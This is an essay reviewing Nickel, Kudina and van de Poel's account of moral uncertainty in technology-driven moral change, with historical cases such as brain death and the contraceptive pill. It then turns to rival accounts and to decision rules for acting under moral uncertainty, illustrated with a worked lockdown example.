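# Moral uncertainty when technology changes values: the account of Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel

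## What earlier theories of technology and moral change left unexplained

People judge a new technology by moral standards they already hold, such as safety, fairness and respect for privacy. But a widely used technology can change those standards, so that people later judge it partly by norms it helped create. Testing embryos for inherited disease is one example. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that the parents of a severely disabled child once had to bear what God or fate had sent them. Once a test exists, parents who decline it have made a kind of choice, and other people may ask them to justify it. A society that has come to expect such justifications will probably weigh the test differently than it would have beforehand.

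Philosophers of technology use the term "technomoral change" for the process in which technology and moral values, principles and judgments alter one another. Some of these changes pass almost unnoticed, while others cause years of confusion and dispute. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022, *Perspectives on Science* 30(2), 260–283), Philip Nickel of Eindhoven University of Technology and Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel of Delft University of Technology tried to explain the difference. In their view, a technology disrupts morality, or unsettles moral norms, when it makes people unsure which values apply to their situation and leads them to search for an answer. Their account explains disruption but gives no rule for deciding what to do while the moral question is open, a problem other philosophers have discussed at length.

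### Cold morality and hot ethics

Nickel and his co-authors began from a theory that Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink set out in a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009). Swierstra and his colleagues wanted a method for thinking ahead about how a technology might change morality. They argued that nobody can predict these changes, but that one can write plausible stories about them, which citizens can use when they discuss whether they want the technology.

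Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink base their method on a view of morality taken from the American pragmatist John Dewey. On this view, morality consists mostly of routines, moral habits that people follow without reflecting on them. A routine starts as a deliberate answer to a practical conflict, and afterwards people stop noticing it. In an example the chapter borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, it never occurs to normal people to kill an obnoxious colleague, so they don't have to reject the idea on moral grounds. People become aware of a routine only when someone breaks it, when it conflicts with another routine, or when it fails to deal with a new problem. Then they begin to argue, and morality turns into ethics. The chapter describes morality as "cold" and ethics as "hot" (Nickel and his co-authors write "cool" instead of "cold").

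They also distinguish three levels of morality, which Nickel and colleagues summarize as general values, mid-level principles and specific judgments. The top level consists of abstract principles such as autonomy or the avoidance of harm. The middle level adapts these principles to a particular practice, so in medicine autonomy becomes the requirement of a patient's informed consent. The bottom level consists of concrete questions, such as whether a doctor should ask a ten-year-old for consent. The original authors expected the upper levels to change most slowly, and compared the three to a landscape seen from a speeding train, where the foreground rushes past and the horizon hardly moves. They admitted exceptions, such as the very old beliefs about a natural hierarchy between men and women, which gave way within a few decades.

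A controversy then goes through four stages, which the authors call status quo, novelty, conflict and closure. Their example is an imaginary drug that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Before the drug, some people treat obesity as a failure of self-control and others blame an unhealthy environment. Doctors first prescribe the drug to patients whom no other therapy has helped. Borderline patients then demand it too, internet sales make it impossible to control, and it becomes a lifestyle product. By then people regard obesity as a disease instead of a sin, and self-control has turned into "a quaint form of masochism". Nobody in the scenario gives up the principles of autonomy, benevolence or avoiding harm, but people reinterpret them in the drug's favour.

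Part of the mechanism is the old maxim that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a device that makes something possible may create a new duty or make an old ideal easier to live by. But the authors were not determinists. They wrote that technology never settles whether morals will change or in which direction, and that people may end a controversy by altering the technology to fit their morals.

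They also saw that moral change makes a technology hard to evaluate, because the evaluator must decide whether to judge it by present or future morals. They rejected an automatic preference for present morals, since later generations may have learned something. They also rejected deferring to future morals, because by then interests and habits will have grown up around the technology and people will find it hard to imagine living without it. They advised comparing the two in imagination now, while alternatives are still open.

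This is a rich way of anticipating arguments, but it uses a single idea to explain why some technologies cause moral upheaval. As Swierstra later put it, technology destabilizes routines, people reflect and argue, and their arguments may or may not settle into new routines.

### Three worries about the theory

Nickel and colleagues doubted that a change of routines could explain so much. They imagined a world where one year there is no contraceptive pill and everyone urges chastity, and the next year the pill is on sale and everyone celebrates reproductive autonomy. People there need time to break old habits, as they would after moving from the country to the city. The old and new routines are incompatible, yet nobody is perplexed and no fierce debate breaks out, so routines can change without disruption.

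A thought experiment of this sort shows only what is possible. A defender of the 2009 theory could also reply that the old routine in the imagined world was never destabilized in the relevant sense, because nobody questioned it. That reply is fair, but the defender would then have to explain why people question some routines and abandon others without objection. Answering that people notice a routine when someone breaks it is not enough, since many people in the imagined world break the old rule without anyone questioning it.

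Disruption can also come without any change of routine. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel mention a quantum computer, and a chip that would let parents select characteristics of their offspring. If such a technology became feasible, the prospect alone might unsettle people before anyone had used it, perhaps so badly that they would cling to their present values more fiercely than before. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink designed their method for technologies that did not yet exist, and they expected people to argue over promises and fears well before anyone's habits had changed. But the objection does reveal an ambiguity about how disruption ends. When a debate produces no new routine, people may have stubbornly returned to the old one, or they may be stuck in an impasse. The theory describes both outcomes in the same way, although they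 are very different for the society concerned.

The remaining worry is about the picture of a single society moving from one routine to the next. A technology may add norms without removing any. For example, new ideas of privacy formed around Google's augmented-reality glasses alongside the dominant one. Different groups can then live by different norms for some time, which becomes a problem when someone has to write a regulation or settle a dispute and finds no common norms to apply. Swierstra noticed something similar when he observed that many people still valued chastity after the pill arrived, and he denied that a new device simply abolishes the norms it challenges. But he was describing old norms that persist despite being challenged, which differ somewhat from new norms that develop alongside them.

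Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel call these three worries together the explanatory gap. A theory without the gap would identify which features of certain technologies disrupt morality, and which people they disrupt. It would also be useful in practice, because the 2009 theory was supposed to help people anticipate disturbances, and people cannot anticipate very precisely what they cannot explain. Nickel and his colleagues did not claim that the worries amount to a rival theory, and they warned in a footnote to the accepted manuscript that the worries do not structure their own historical cases. A reader could therefore accept that the gap exists and still doubt that uncertainty fills it.

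The earlier work did mention uncertainty. Swierstra wrote that the dynamism of modern societies leads to "endemic moral uncertainty and controversy", but he described this as a result of constant change and did not use it to explain why some changes are disruptive and others are not.

### Baker's moral revolutions

Other fields had studied moral change without much reference to technology. One body of research treats social norms, such as those about smoking in public, as products of a kind of natural selection, in which people keep a norm while incentives favour it and drop it when they shift. Nickel and colleagues understandably found little help in this. If people simply switch practices when incentives change, moral change is as smooth as in the imaginary world where everyone adopts the pill without difficulty.

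Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel found the American philosopher Robert Baker's account more promising. In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019), Baker modelled moral change on Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn had argued that scientists ordinarily work within a paradigm, a general way of seeing their subject, and solve the puzzles that arise within it. Sometimes they find anomalies, which are results that don't fit the paradigm. If anomalies mount up and an alternative attracts enough followers, scientists abandon the old paradigm for the new one, as astronomers did when they adopted a sun-centred model. For Baker, a moral paradigm is the framework of standards for character and conduct that members of a community have internalized.

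Baker calls a change a moral revolution when people deliberately replace such a paradigm. His opening example is the campaign for gay rights. In a moral reform, people deliberately change particular rules but leave the paradigm alone. British campaigners did this after the First World War when they won state support for children born outside marriage. They presented the children as innocent victims and did not attack the ideal of female chastity. Moral drift is change that nobody set out to produce. Attitudes to illegitimacy in the United States drifted without a concerted campaign. Divorce became easier, contraception became available, and the category gradually lost its point.

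These distinctions gave Baker a way to tell moral upheaval from ordinary moral change, which the 2009 theory lacked. Nickel and his co-authors had two objections to his account. First, Baker treats dissidents as essential, and so pushes technology and economic conditions into the background. When he describes how British women in the nineteenth century demanded public latrines, against Victorian ideas of femininity, he focuses on advocacy groups, although the invention and spread of the flushing toilet surely contributed. Second, Baker left out the part of Kuhn that they found most useful. Kuhn wrote that "a period of pronounced professional insecurity" generally comes before a new theory, because scientists persistently fail to solve the old puzzles. Baker mostly describes revolutionaries in conflict with other people, rather than the perplexity Kuhn found among scientists.

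The American case supports the complaint about dissidents better than Nickel and his co-authors seem to have noticed. They write that paradigms change in revolutions but not in reform or drift. John Danaher reads Baker differently in *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020), a discussion of Baker's book on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. On his reading, Baker held that the ideal of chastity itself faded away in the United States, partly because of contraceptive technology, so the change there was at first more radical than the British reform. Yet Baker classes the episode as drift solely because nobody intended it. If Danaher is right, Baker's categories sort changes by whether someone intended them, and a very deep change can fall outside the class of revolutions.

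Danaher also doubts that anyone can draw the line between a paradigm and a rule. Hostility to illegitimate children counts here as a rule that follows from a paradigm of chastity, but it could instead count as a paradigm in its own right, which would make the British reform a revolution.

The complaint about perplexity needs some qualification. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues report in their survey, *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, that Baker does use moral counterparts of Kuhn's anomalies and crises, and that his dissidents experience a moral anomaly before they act. He also gives the stethoscope and the microscope a part in turning Americans against abortion in the nineteenth century. The disagreement is therefore one of emphasis. In Baker's account a few people are troubled and then struggle to change everyone else, whereas Nickel and his co-authors wanted an account in which ordinary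 people find themselves in difficulty because circumstances have changed around them. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) support them on the neglect of technology, reporting in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* that scholars of moral revolutions discussed its influence only occasionally and had no systematic account of it.

Some philosophers reject the comparison with Kuhn. Klenk and colleagues report that Palmer and Schagrin argued in 1978 that anomaly, crisis and paradigm replacement have no real equivalents in morality, and that Pleasants replied forty years later that their idea of normal science was too strict. This dispute matters more for Baker than for Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel. They need Kuhn's observation that people grow insecure when familiar ways of solving problems fail, which could hold for morality even if moral paradigms do not exist.

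### The usual definition of moral uncertainty

Moral philosophers already had a term for roughly this kind of insecurity, "moral uncertainty", but they used it narrowly. Lockhart's 2000 definition, which Nickel and colleagues cite, describes a situation in which people do not know how they ought to act because different moral theories recommend different actions and they do not know which theory is correct. For example, someone might be able to do slightly more good overall by breaking a promise. A utilitarian theory, on which the right act is the one with the best results, favours breaking it, while a theory that gives promises independent weight may favour keeping it. The person understands both recommendations but does not know which theory to believe. This definition suits philosophers who want a decision rule, because it gives them a list of theories to which they can assign degrees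 of confidence.

Bykvist (2017) defines moral uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains after the empirical facts are fixed. This definition does not require a choice between theories. Someone who knows everything about how farmers raise and slaughter pigs but still cannot tell whether eating pork is wrong is morally uncertain in this sense, even if they have never heard of utilitarianism. But the definition assumes that one can separate the factual questions from the moral ones and imagine the factual ones answered.

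Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel dropped both requirements. On their account, people are morally uncertain when they are unsure which values, norms or moral concepts apply to a situation, or how to apply them. This includes people who do not yet have the concept they need to describe the situation.

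## How uncertainty and shared inquiry make a technology disruptive

A moral theory gives little help to people who lack the concepts to describe their situation, because they cannot yet say what they want to judge. Nickel and colleagues base their explanation of disruption on this predicament, which begins when a technology gives people a new choice. People try to judge the choice with their existing concepts and find that these don't settle it.

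This is distressing when the choice is one's own. It also takes effort to work out a new way of seeing the matter and explain it to other people, who may not listen or may disapprove. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel regard this personal distress as the core of what disruption feels like. (Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, had already asked whether such uncertainty is itself a harm.)

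The distress sets off moral inquiry, the search for values and concepts that would resolve the uncertainty. The idea comes from Dewey, and *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) explains it more fully. Inquiry starts from what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, which feels wrong before anyone can say why. People first have to work out what the problem is. They then treat possible answers, often rules that worked in similar situations, as hypotheses. They act on a rule, reinterpret it to suit the new circumstances, and try another if the unease persists. The search is therefore more intelligent than trial and error, though nobody knows beforehand what will work.

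An answer found by one person ends the uncertainty only if the relevant group accepts it. Inquiry fails if the participants reject every proposal, or if they agree on one but the wider public does not understand or approve of it. It can also turn into politics, when people take fixed positions and stop looking for an answer. A dispute counts as inquiry only while consensus remains possible. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel define moral disruption as the attempt to close the gap in shared concepts. This definition is slightly odd because it applies the word "disruption" to the attempt more than to the gap itself.

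### How doctors came to doubt who was dead

The mechanical ventilator, which dates from the early 1950s, pumps air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe, which keeps their hearts beating. Some of these patients showed no brain activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical signals. Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew* that before the ventilator, when either the brain or the heart failed, the other soon failed too. Doctors therefore did not need to ask which failure made a person dead.

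In 1955, according to Nickel and colleagues, the neurologist C. Miller Fisher said that doctors had "no language" for the condition of their comatose patients and no way of rating it, so examinations were "chaotic". Two years later Bruno Haid, who headed the anaesthesia section of the university surgical clinic in Innsbruck, asked the pope whether doctors must use a ventilator even in hopeless cases, whether they may remove it if the patient's deep unconsciousness has not improved after several days, and whether a patient whose blood circulates only because of the machine is already dead.

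In *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*, Pius XII (1957) answered the questions about treatment plainly. He said that doctors may use the ventilator and may also remove it. They normally need not use it, because the duty to preserve life requires only ordinary means and the ventilator was an extraordinary one. He left the definition of death to doctors, and said that in cases of insoluble doubt one should generally presume that the patient is alive.

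Nickel and his co-authors write instead that the pope declined to answer, and they treat two American newspaper reports as a sign of public confusion. One paper said that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a patient alive, and the other said that they could withdraw artificial methods. Nickel and his co-authors thought the pope could hardly have meant to permit both. But he did permit both, so each newspaper seems to have reported half of his answer, and the reports are weak evidence that the public was confused.

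The address is nonetheless good evidence of how doubt about a fact becomes moral doubt. The pope did not need to know whether a patient was dead to say when doctors might withdraw treatment, because an old distinction between ordinary and extraordinary means covered the case. But only the living can receive the last rites, so he allowed priests to give them conditionally when doctors were in doubt. Inheritance and marriage also depended on whether the patient was dead, and so, increasingly, did surgery. Surgeons had transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, and they first transplanted a heart in 1967. They could take a heart only from a dead donor, so if they did not know whether the donor was dead, they did not know whether they were allowed to operate. More measurements could not settle the matter by themselves, because the doubt was partly about whether the word "dead" applies to a body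 with a beating heart and no working brain.

Several groups looked for an answer. Neuroscientists studied what a flat EEG meant. At a symposium in 1966, transplant surgeons debated whether to redefine death but could not agree, and some warned against doing so merely to obtain organs. These inquiries came together in a Harvard Medical School committee of ten doctors, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. Its 1968 report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Its stated reasons were that comatose patients were a burden on their families and hospitals, and that obsolete criteria could cause controversy when surgeons sought organs.

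The patient had to be completely unresponsive, without reflexes, and unable to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat EEG would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out low body temperature and sedatives, and repeat the tests at least a day later. They were to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, since otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive.

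The committee acknowledged moral and religious issues, but called the application of its criteria "solely a medical issue". It hoped that a good definition would make several problems "disappear". In effect, it answered a moral question by answering a factual one. The rule against taking vital organs from living people did not change, but more people now counted as dead.

### The pregnancy test and the pill

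The home pregnancy test, which Nickel and colleagues date to the late 1970s, let women find out for themselves whether they were pregnant instead of learning it from a doctor. Most of the users whose recollections they cite took the test alone and decided what to do before telling anyone. Many still went to a doctor, but only after deciding. The case therefore raises a further question about who has the authority to establish that a woman is pregnant. It also shows that a technology can expose people while giving them privacy. Women had to buy the kit in public, at a time when magazines and health officials associated it with promiscuity, and many travelled to another town to do so.

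However, this case offers the weakest evidence of moral uncertainty of the three. One man recalled sniffing the test his wife had handed him because he did not know what it was, but he was puzzled about an object rather than about a moral question. Other users were relieved or grateful. Doctors worried mainly that women would misread the result, and a practitioner who wrote to a journal in 1976 to demand legal limits on the kits does not sound uncertain.

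The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, provides better evidence. It raised a different question for almost every group. Students and staff at a Californian university were unsure whether the campus health service should supply it. Adolescents had to work out what they thought of casual sex. Some doctors asked whether a drug taken for social reasons was medical treatment, and whether family planning clinics or ordinary physicians should be in charge of it. Many Catholics softened their views, while the Church's leaders mostly did not. Black American women had reason to distrust birth control programmes, given the history of white control over Black sexuality, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

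### Who was uncertain, about what, and when

Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel concluded from these histories that the uncertainty was not between moral theories. Even the doctors and scholars who debated brain death asked how to classify a patient, not whether utilitarianism was true. Bykvist's broader definition does not fit either, because people also disagreed about the central fact.

The uncertainty also varied with a person's position, which the authors call differential disruption. It affected users and prospective users first. Women had to decide whether to seek the pill or the test, and doctors whether to offer them. With the ventilator, only the professionals had such a choice, since there is no evidence that patients could ask for one. Professionals also worried about standards and about who should have discretion. The authors found that people further from the technology took political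 positions more often and made less effort to answer a practical question. Differential disruption is probably their most useful finding, because it gives investigators a reason to ask who controls a device and who must decide about using it.

Finally, they conclude that the record of uncertainty begins up to several years after a technology is introduced and can end while public controversy continues. This may happen because people have answered the question for themselves or because politics has displaced the inquiry. The historical record is a poor guide to this timing, since people can be perplexed for years before anyone interviews them or prints their letters.

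The later history of brain death supports the finding only in part. Clinton describes how American states passed differing laws from 1970 onwards, until a model statute of 1980 brought most of them into line. Under it, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. The drafters deliberately did not explain how the two standards were related, because they feared that a philosophical argument would cost them support. Doctors and legislators could therefore proceed without settling the conceptual question. That question has since resurfaced. More families now challenge the diagnosis in court, and doctors cannot reliably test every function of the brain. An attempt to revise the statute began in 2020 but was paused indefinitely in 2023.

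These cases do not test the theory. Nickel and colleagues chose them partly because sources were available and other scholars had already discussed them, and they admit that the cases lie in a "narrow band". Hopster and colleagues likewise complain that research on technomoral change draws mostly on biomedicine, and suggest looking at farming, warfare and sanitation. People had also already described all three cases as revolutions. A proper test would need technologies that changed people's habits without perplexing them, to check whether moral uncertainty was really missing. The refrigerator might serve, since it ended ice deliveries without causing such perplexity.

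### What inquiry can do to values

A successful inquiry may change the values people started with. Van de Poel and Kudina regard values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and share to some extent. They distinguish three kinds of change. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for the case at hand. For example, Jane has four slices of bread to share with her brother, finds that she is much hungrier than he is, and concludes that a just division gives her three. If many people reach similar conclusions in many situations, justice may come to mean distribution by need in general, which is value adaptation. In value emergence, people form a new value because existing ones don't help. Their example is sustainability. Foresters in Germany had the term in 1713, but it became a general value only in the twentieth century.

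When Google introduced its Glass headset in 2013, it presented privacy as the user's control over information. This idea did not help people near the wearer, who could not tell whether the device was filming them. They began to think of privacy in other ways, for instance as being left alone in public. Van de Poel and Kudina call this dynamism if the new ideas applied only to Glass, and adaptation if they spread to other technologies.

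Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel classify the right to be forgotten as adaptation. The internet kept old information available, and people found that they could lose a job over an old photograph or a sentence they had served long ago. After many individual complaints and a European court case against Google, Europeans gained a right in 2014 to have some material removed. But the authors concede that this could also be emergence, or dynamism, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people not to disclose some past convictions. The classification depends on how broadly one describes the original value, so the three kinds are more useful for describing a change than for explaining it. Brain death doesn't fit any of them very well, because people revised the concept of death and kept the value.

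Van de Poel and Kudina also write that value change may not require moral uncertainty. A clash between people's immediate reactions and their general values may produce open controversy instead of uncertainty. This is compatible with the account of disruption, as long as that account is not taken to explain every change in values.

### Is the account too intellectual, and does it neglect power?

Nickel and colleagues claim that whenever a technology disrupts behaviour there is "always a moment of moral uncertainty", which people may feel only as unease. This is their reply to the worry that a theory of uncertainty and inquiry explains changes in what people believe but not in what they do. Including unease makes the theory less intellectual but also harder to refute, because if any unease counts as uncertainty, it is difficult to imagine a disruption that would contradict the account. The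 word "always" is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion, a page later, that social media may disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty.

Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel answer the charge that they neglect power by saying that power struggles matter but do not constitute disruption. When car makers used software to cheat emissions tests, there was a struggle over a new technology, but people were indignant rather than uncertain because they knew that cheating was wrong. The example shows that a power struggle is not enough for moral disruption, but it does not show how far power determines which questions people get to ask or whose answer prevails.

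Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel's own cases suggest that it matters a good deal who is uncertain and who takes part in the inquiry. Hopster and colleagues point out that the American campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped fund the research behind the pill because they already wanted women to control their fertility. For them, the technology that perplexed others was a means to a settled moral goal. In the brain-death case, Harvard Medical School's committee thought it "unsound and undesirable" to force families to make the decision, and gave it to doctors. In May 1968, before the report appeared, surgeons in Virginia had removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, without his family's consent. The family sued, but Clinton recounts that the doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead by neurological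 standards. His relatives were as closely affected by the new definition as anyone, but they took part in the inquiry only through the lawsuit they lost.

### Disruption as a loss of deep agreement

In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) rejects what he calls the epistemic account of disruption. He argues that heated debate, personal stakes and the risk of failure are normal in healthy inquiry, in ethics as much as in science, where stubborn rivals often improve the theory that eventually wins. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat them as signs of disruption. He also finds the account not social enough, because it treats a group's uncertainty as the sum of its members' uncertainty.

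For Lane, disruption is the breakdown of "deep agreement", a shared and mostly tacit sense of how to go on applying a concept or rule. People need this even to disagree, since otherwise they could not tell what would count as a good argument. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules and on an example of Saul Kripke's. Suppose someone who has never added numbers larger than 57 is asked to add 57 and 68. Lane thinks that nothing in the person's mind can make 125 the right answer rather than 5, and that the standard comes from the community's agreement about what counts as adding in the same way. Similarly, no fact about how doctors had used the word "dead" determined whether it applied to a patient on a ventilator. The community had to come to recognize an answer before it could say that this had been the right way to go on.

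Julia Hermann had earlier connected Wittgenstein's ideas about certainty with disruptive technology. The related paper *Moral certainty, deep disagreement, and disruption* argues that people can restore common conceptual ground if they keep dealing with one another and put their moral concerns into words together.

The 2022 definition gives Lane's first objection some force, because it does identify disruption with the effort to repair a conceptual gap. But he makes the rival account sound narrower than it is when he compares its uncertainty to needing more clues for a puzzle. Fisher and his colleagues lacked a language, and Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel explicitly say that people may have to invent concepts. The history of brain death also doesn't fit very well with Lane's claim that disruption makes progress through inquiry impossible. The surgeons of 1966 disagreed about what death was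 but could still discuss it, and two years later the Harvard committee had criteria that most doctors accepted.

He acknowledges that his view also has a drawback. If agreement has no deeper explanation, neither does its collapse, and a technology is only the occasion for the collapse, not its cause. Nobody could then explain or predict which technologies will be disruptive. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel also leave open how best to anticipate disruption, but they at least identify conditions that someone could investigate, such as who has access to a technology and who controls its use.

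## How to decide while the moral question is open

Someone who could predict that a technology would disrupt morality would still have to decide whether to introduce it, and on what terms. That decision depends partly on whether the uncertainty itself counts against the technology. Nickel developed two answers to this question in his 2020 paper, without choosing between them.

### Is moral uncertainty a harm?

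Nickel takes harm to be a serious setback to a person's interests. He counts moral uncertainty as a harm because people who don't know their obligations cannot properly act on them. They also don't know what others owe them, so they cannot tell whom to trust or blame. People generally dislike uncertainty, and psychologists have found that they prefer a gamble with known chances to one whose chances nobody can estimate. But Nickel does not think the unpleasant feeling is the harm. Grief and shame are unpleasant too, and they are responses to something bad that has already happened.

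On this account, a technology harms people even when it makes them doubt a bad rule, which seems odd. It also seems odd to call uncertainty a harm when it is part of a conscientious person's careful deliberation. Nickel's qualified harm account therefore makes exceptions for uncertainty that is part of moral progress or expresses virtuous deliberation.

Both exceptions are narrower than they look. A family that had to decide in 1975 whether to withdraw a teenager's ventilator might have deliberated admirably, but the choice would still have been forced on them. Nickel compares this to putting someone in deadly danger, which is just as harmful if the victim behaves bravely. The exception for progress has a problem with timing, because later events cannot make earlier uncertainty harmless. Nickel suggests that, while people are still uncertain, there may already be a fact about whether the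 change is for the best. But a technology can develop in several directions, so there is often no such fact at the start. Uncertainty would then be harmful at first and stop being harmful once the outcome was fixed, which he admits is strange.

There may be a simpler way to deal with progress. People who confidently follow a mistaken norm don't know their obligations either, so they lose no moral knowledge when they begin to doubt it. But they do lose a shared understanding of what they can expect from one another. If this is right, the harm account is more convincing about trust and accountability than about individual knowledge.

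Nickel applies both accounts to the mass collection of health data. Hospitals share patient files and scans with private companies, which combine them with data from health apps. This might improve medical research, but it might also breach privacy and misclassify people about whom there is little data. Patients don't know whether solidarity obliges them to share their data or they may refuse, or what the recipients owe them in return. Both accounts lead to much the same guidance. On the harm account, this uncertainty is already a harm that someone ought to prevent, reduce or compensate. On the qualified account, it may turn out to be harmless, but nobody knows that yet, and those who create a risk of harm have a duty to reduce it.

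The two could still diverge in practice. Nickel warns that people convinced that mass data collection is for the best will be tempted to discount the uncertainty it causes. He makes only general recommendations: building resilience, reducing hazards, and keeping policies stable but flexible. A profession can sometimes settle new norms early, but many technologies have no trusted profession in charge of them. Uncertainty is one harm among others, and neither account establishes how large it is, so neither shows that a technology should be withheld because it would leave people unsure.

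A reliable rule for acting under moral uncertainty might remove even that problem, because people could know what to do without knowing which moral view was right. Nickel doubts that such rules help. Philosophers disagree about them so much that the rules are less certain than the obligations they are meant to replace. And if someone followed one, other people might not recognize the reasoning and might blame them anyway.

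### Weighting moral theories by confidence

The best-developed rule is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it as the default for cases where one can compare what is at stake across moral theories. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. The decision-maker multiplies this score by their confidence in the theory, does the same for every theory they take seriously, and adds up the results:

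C(m) = p₁c₁(m) + p₂c₂(m) + … + pₙcₙ(m)

Here C(m) is the expected choiceworthiness of option m, pᵢ is the decision-maker's confidence in theory i, and cᵢ(m) is the score of option m under that theory. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest C(m).

van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, tests the rule on an invented example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A government must choose between no lockdown, a partial one and a full one. To keep the example simple, he supposes that the decision-maker knows what each would do to hospitals, the economy, mental health and freedom, and is unsure only how to judge these effects. Besides utilitarianism, the decision-maker takes seriously a social justice theory, which gives special weight to the most vulnerable, and a libertarian theory, which permits restrictions on freedom only in imminent danger. The table gives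 the decision-maker's confidence in each theory in brackets, followed by the results of three rules.

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarianism (0.2) | MEC total | Borda total | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 2.0 | 0 |

MEC favours the full lockdown. The Borda count uses only each theory's ranking of the options. It gives one point to the lowest, two to the next and three to the highest, then weights the points by confidence in each theory. It favours the partial lockdown. Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest, which here is no lockdown. It ignores confidence, so libertarianism determines the result even though the decision-maker thinks it the least likely of the three theories to be right.

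Following the theory one finds most credible avoids adding up scores, and in this case it leads to a full lockdown. But the result can depend on how one counts theories. Van de Poel imagines someone with 0.2 confidence in utilitarianism and 0.08 in each of ten duty-based theories. That person would have to do what utilitarianism requires even if all ten other theories opposed it. One could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, but on van de Poel's figures a full lockdown and no lockdown tie.

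### The case for trade-offs

MacAskill and his co-authors have a strong argument against rules that consider only which theory is most likely to be true. Suppose someone has 51 per cent confidence in a theory on which an act is permissible and refraining from it is slightly wrong. They have 49 per cent confidence in another, on which the act is gravely wrong and refraining is permissible. It seems reckless to go ahead because of a two-point difference in confidence. Sometimes the best choice may even be an option that is slightly wrong on both theories, if the two alternatives are each permissible on one theory and extremely wrong on the other.

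MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts, for which maximizing expected value is the standard method. In their example, Sophie is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. They think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

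Sophie's difficulty resembles the one that Nickel and colleagues found in the history of brain death, where factual and moral doubts were hard to separate. This gives some support to MEC, which treats both kinds of doubt alike and so doesn't require anyone to separate them. But the rule can only help people who, like Sophie, know what question they are asking.

### Van de Poel's objections

Van de Poel objects that moral theories share no common scale. Multiplying all the libertarian scores in the table by 1.5 would preserve the libertarian ranking of the options and the proportions between their scores. But it would raise the total for no lockdown to 32, above the full lockdown's 31. Libertarianism itself provides no basis for deciding which set of scores is correct.

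MacAskill and colleagues reply that comparisons are sometimes easy. Two versions of utilitarianism might differ only over whether animals count, in which case they presumably give human welfare the same value. MacAskill and colleagues also propose a universal scale. On their view, choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, so two moral theories can assign different amounts of it to the same option, just as two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object. If nobody knows how to scale a theory, a decision-maker can divide their confidence in it among weaker and stronger versions. In the lockdown example, someone who split the 0.2 confidence equally between the original libertarian scores and the larger ones would get 29 for no lockdown, and the full lockdown would again have the highest score.

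Van de Poel answers that even if a universal scale exists, people can't learn from it which numbers to put in the table. This seems right for the lockdown, where the theories differ about much more than one isolated question. Dividing one's confidence among several versions makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on how one divides it.

When theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count. Van de Poel objects that it still adds points from different theories, and so presupposes that they are comparable. The result also depends on how one divides up the options, a weakness that MacAskill and colleagues discuss themselves. Suppose the government adds a slightly worse version of the full lockdown, which all three theories rank immediately below the original. Nobody would choose it, but the original full lockdown now scores 3.0 and the partial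 one 2.8, so the winner changes.

Van de Poel's other objection, which he believes is new, is that MEC leaves a government unable to justify its decision. He asks decision-makers to cite the moral reasons behind a decision and explain why they think those reasons favour it on balance. He doesn't require proof that the decision was objectively right, which nobody could give under uncertainty. A government that used MEC could point to the total of 31 and tell citizens, "You can calculate it for yourself." He finds this technocratic and unsatisfying as a defence of a policy that restricts everyone's freedom.

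A defender of MEC might say that following the procedure is enough to justify the decision, as it is in an election. Van de Poel answers that people accept elections for reasons that don't apply to MEC, which uses one decision-maker's degrees of confidence and has no democratic mandate. The defender might also say that making the right decision matters more than being able to justify it. But it is disputed whether MEC makes right decisions more likely, and van de Poel thinks we can take moral uncertainty seriously in other ways, without sacrificing justification.

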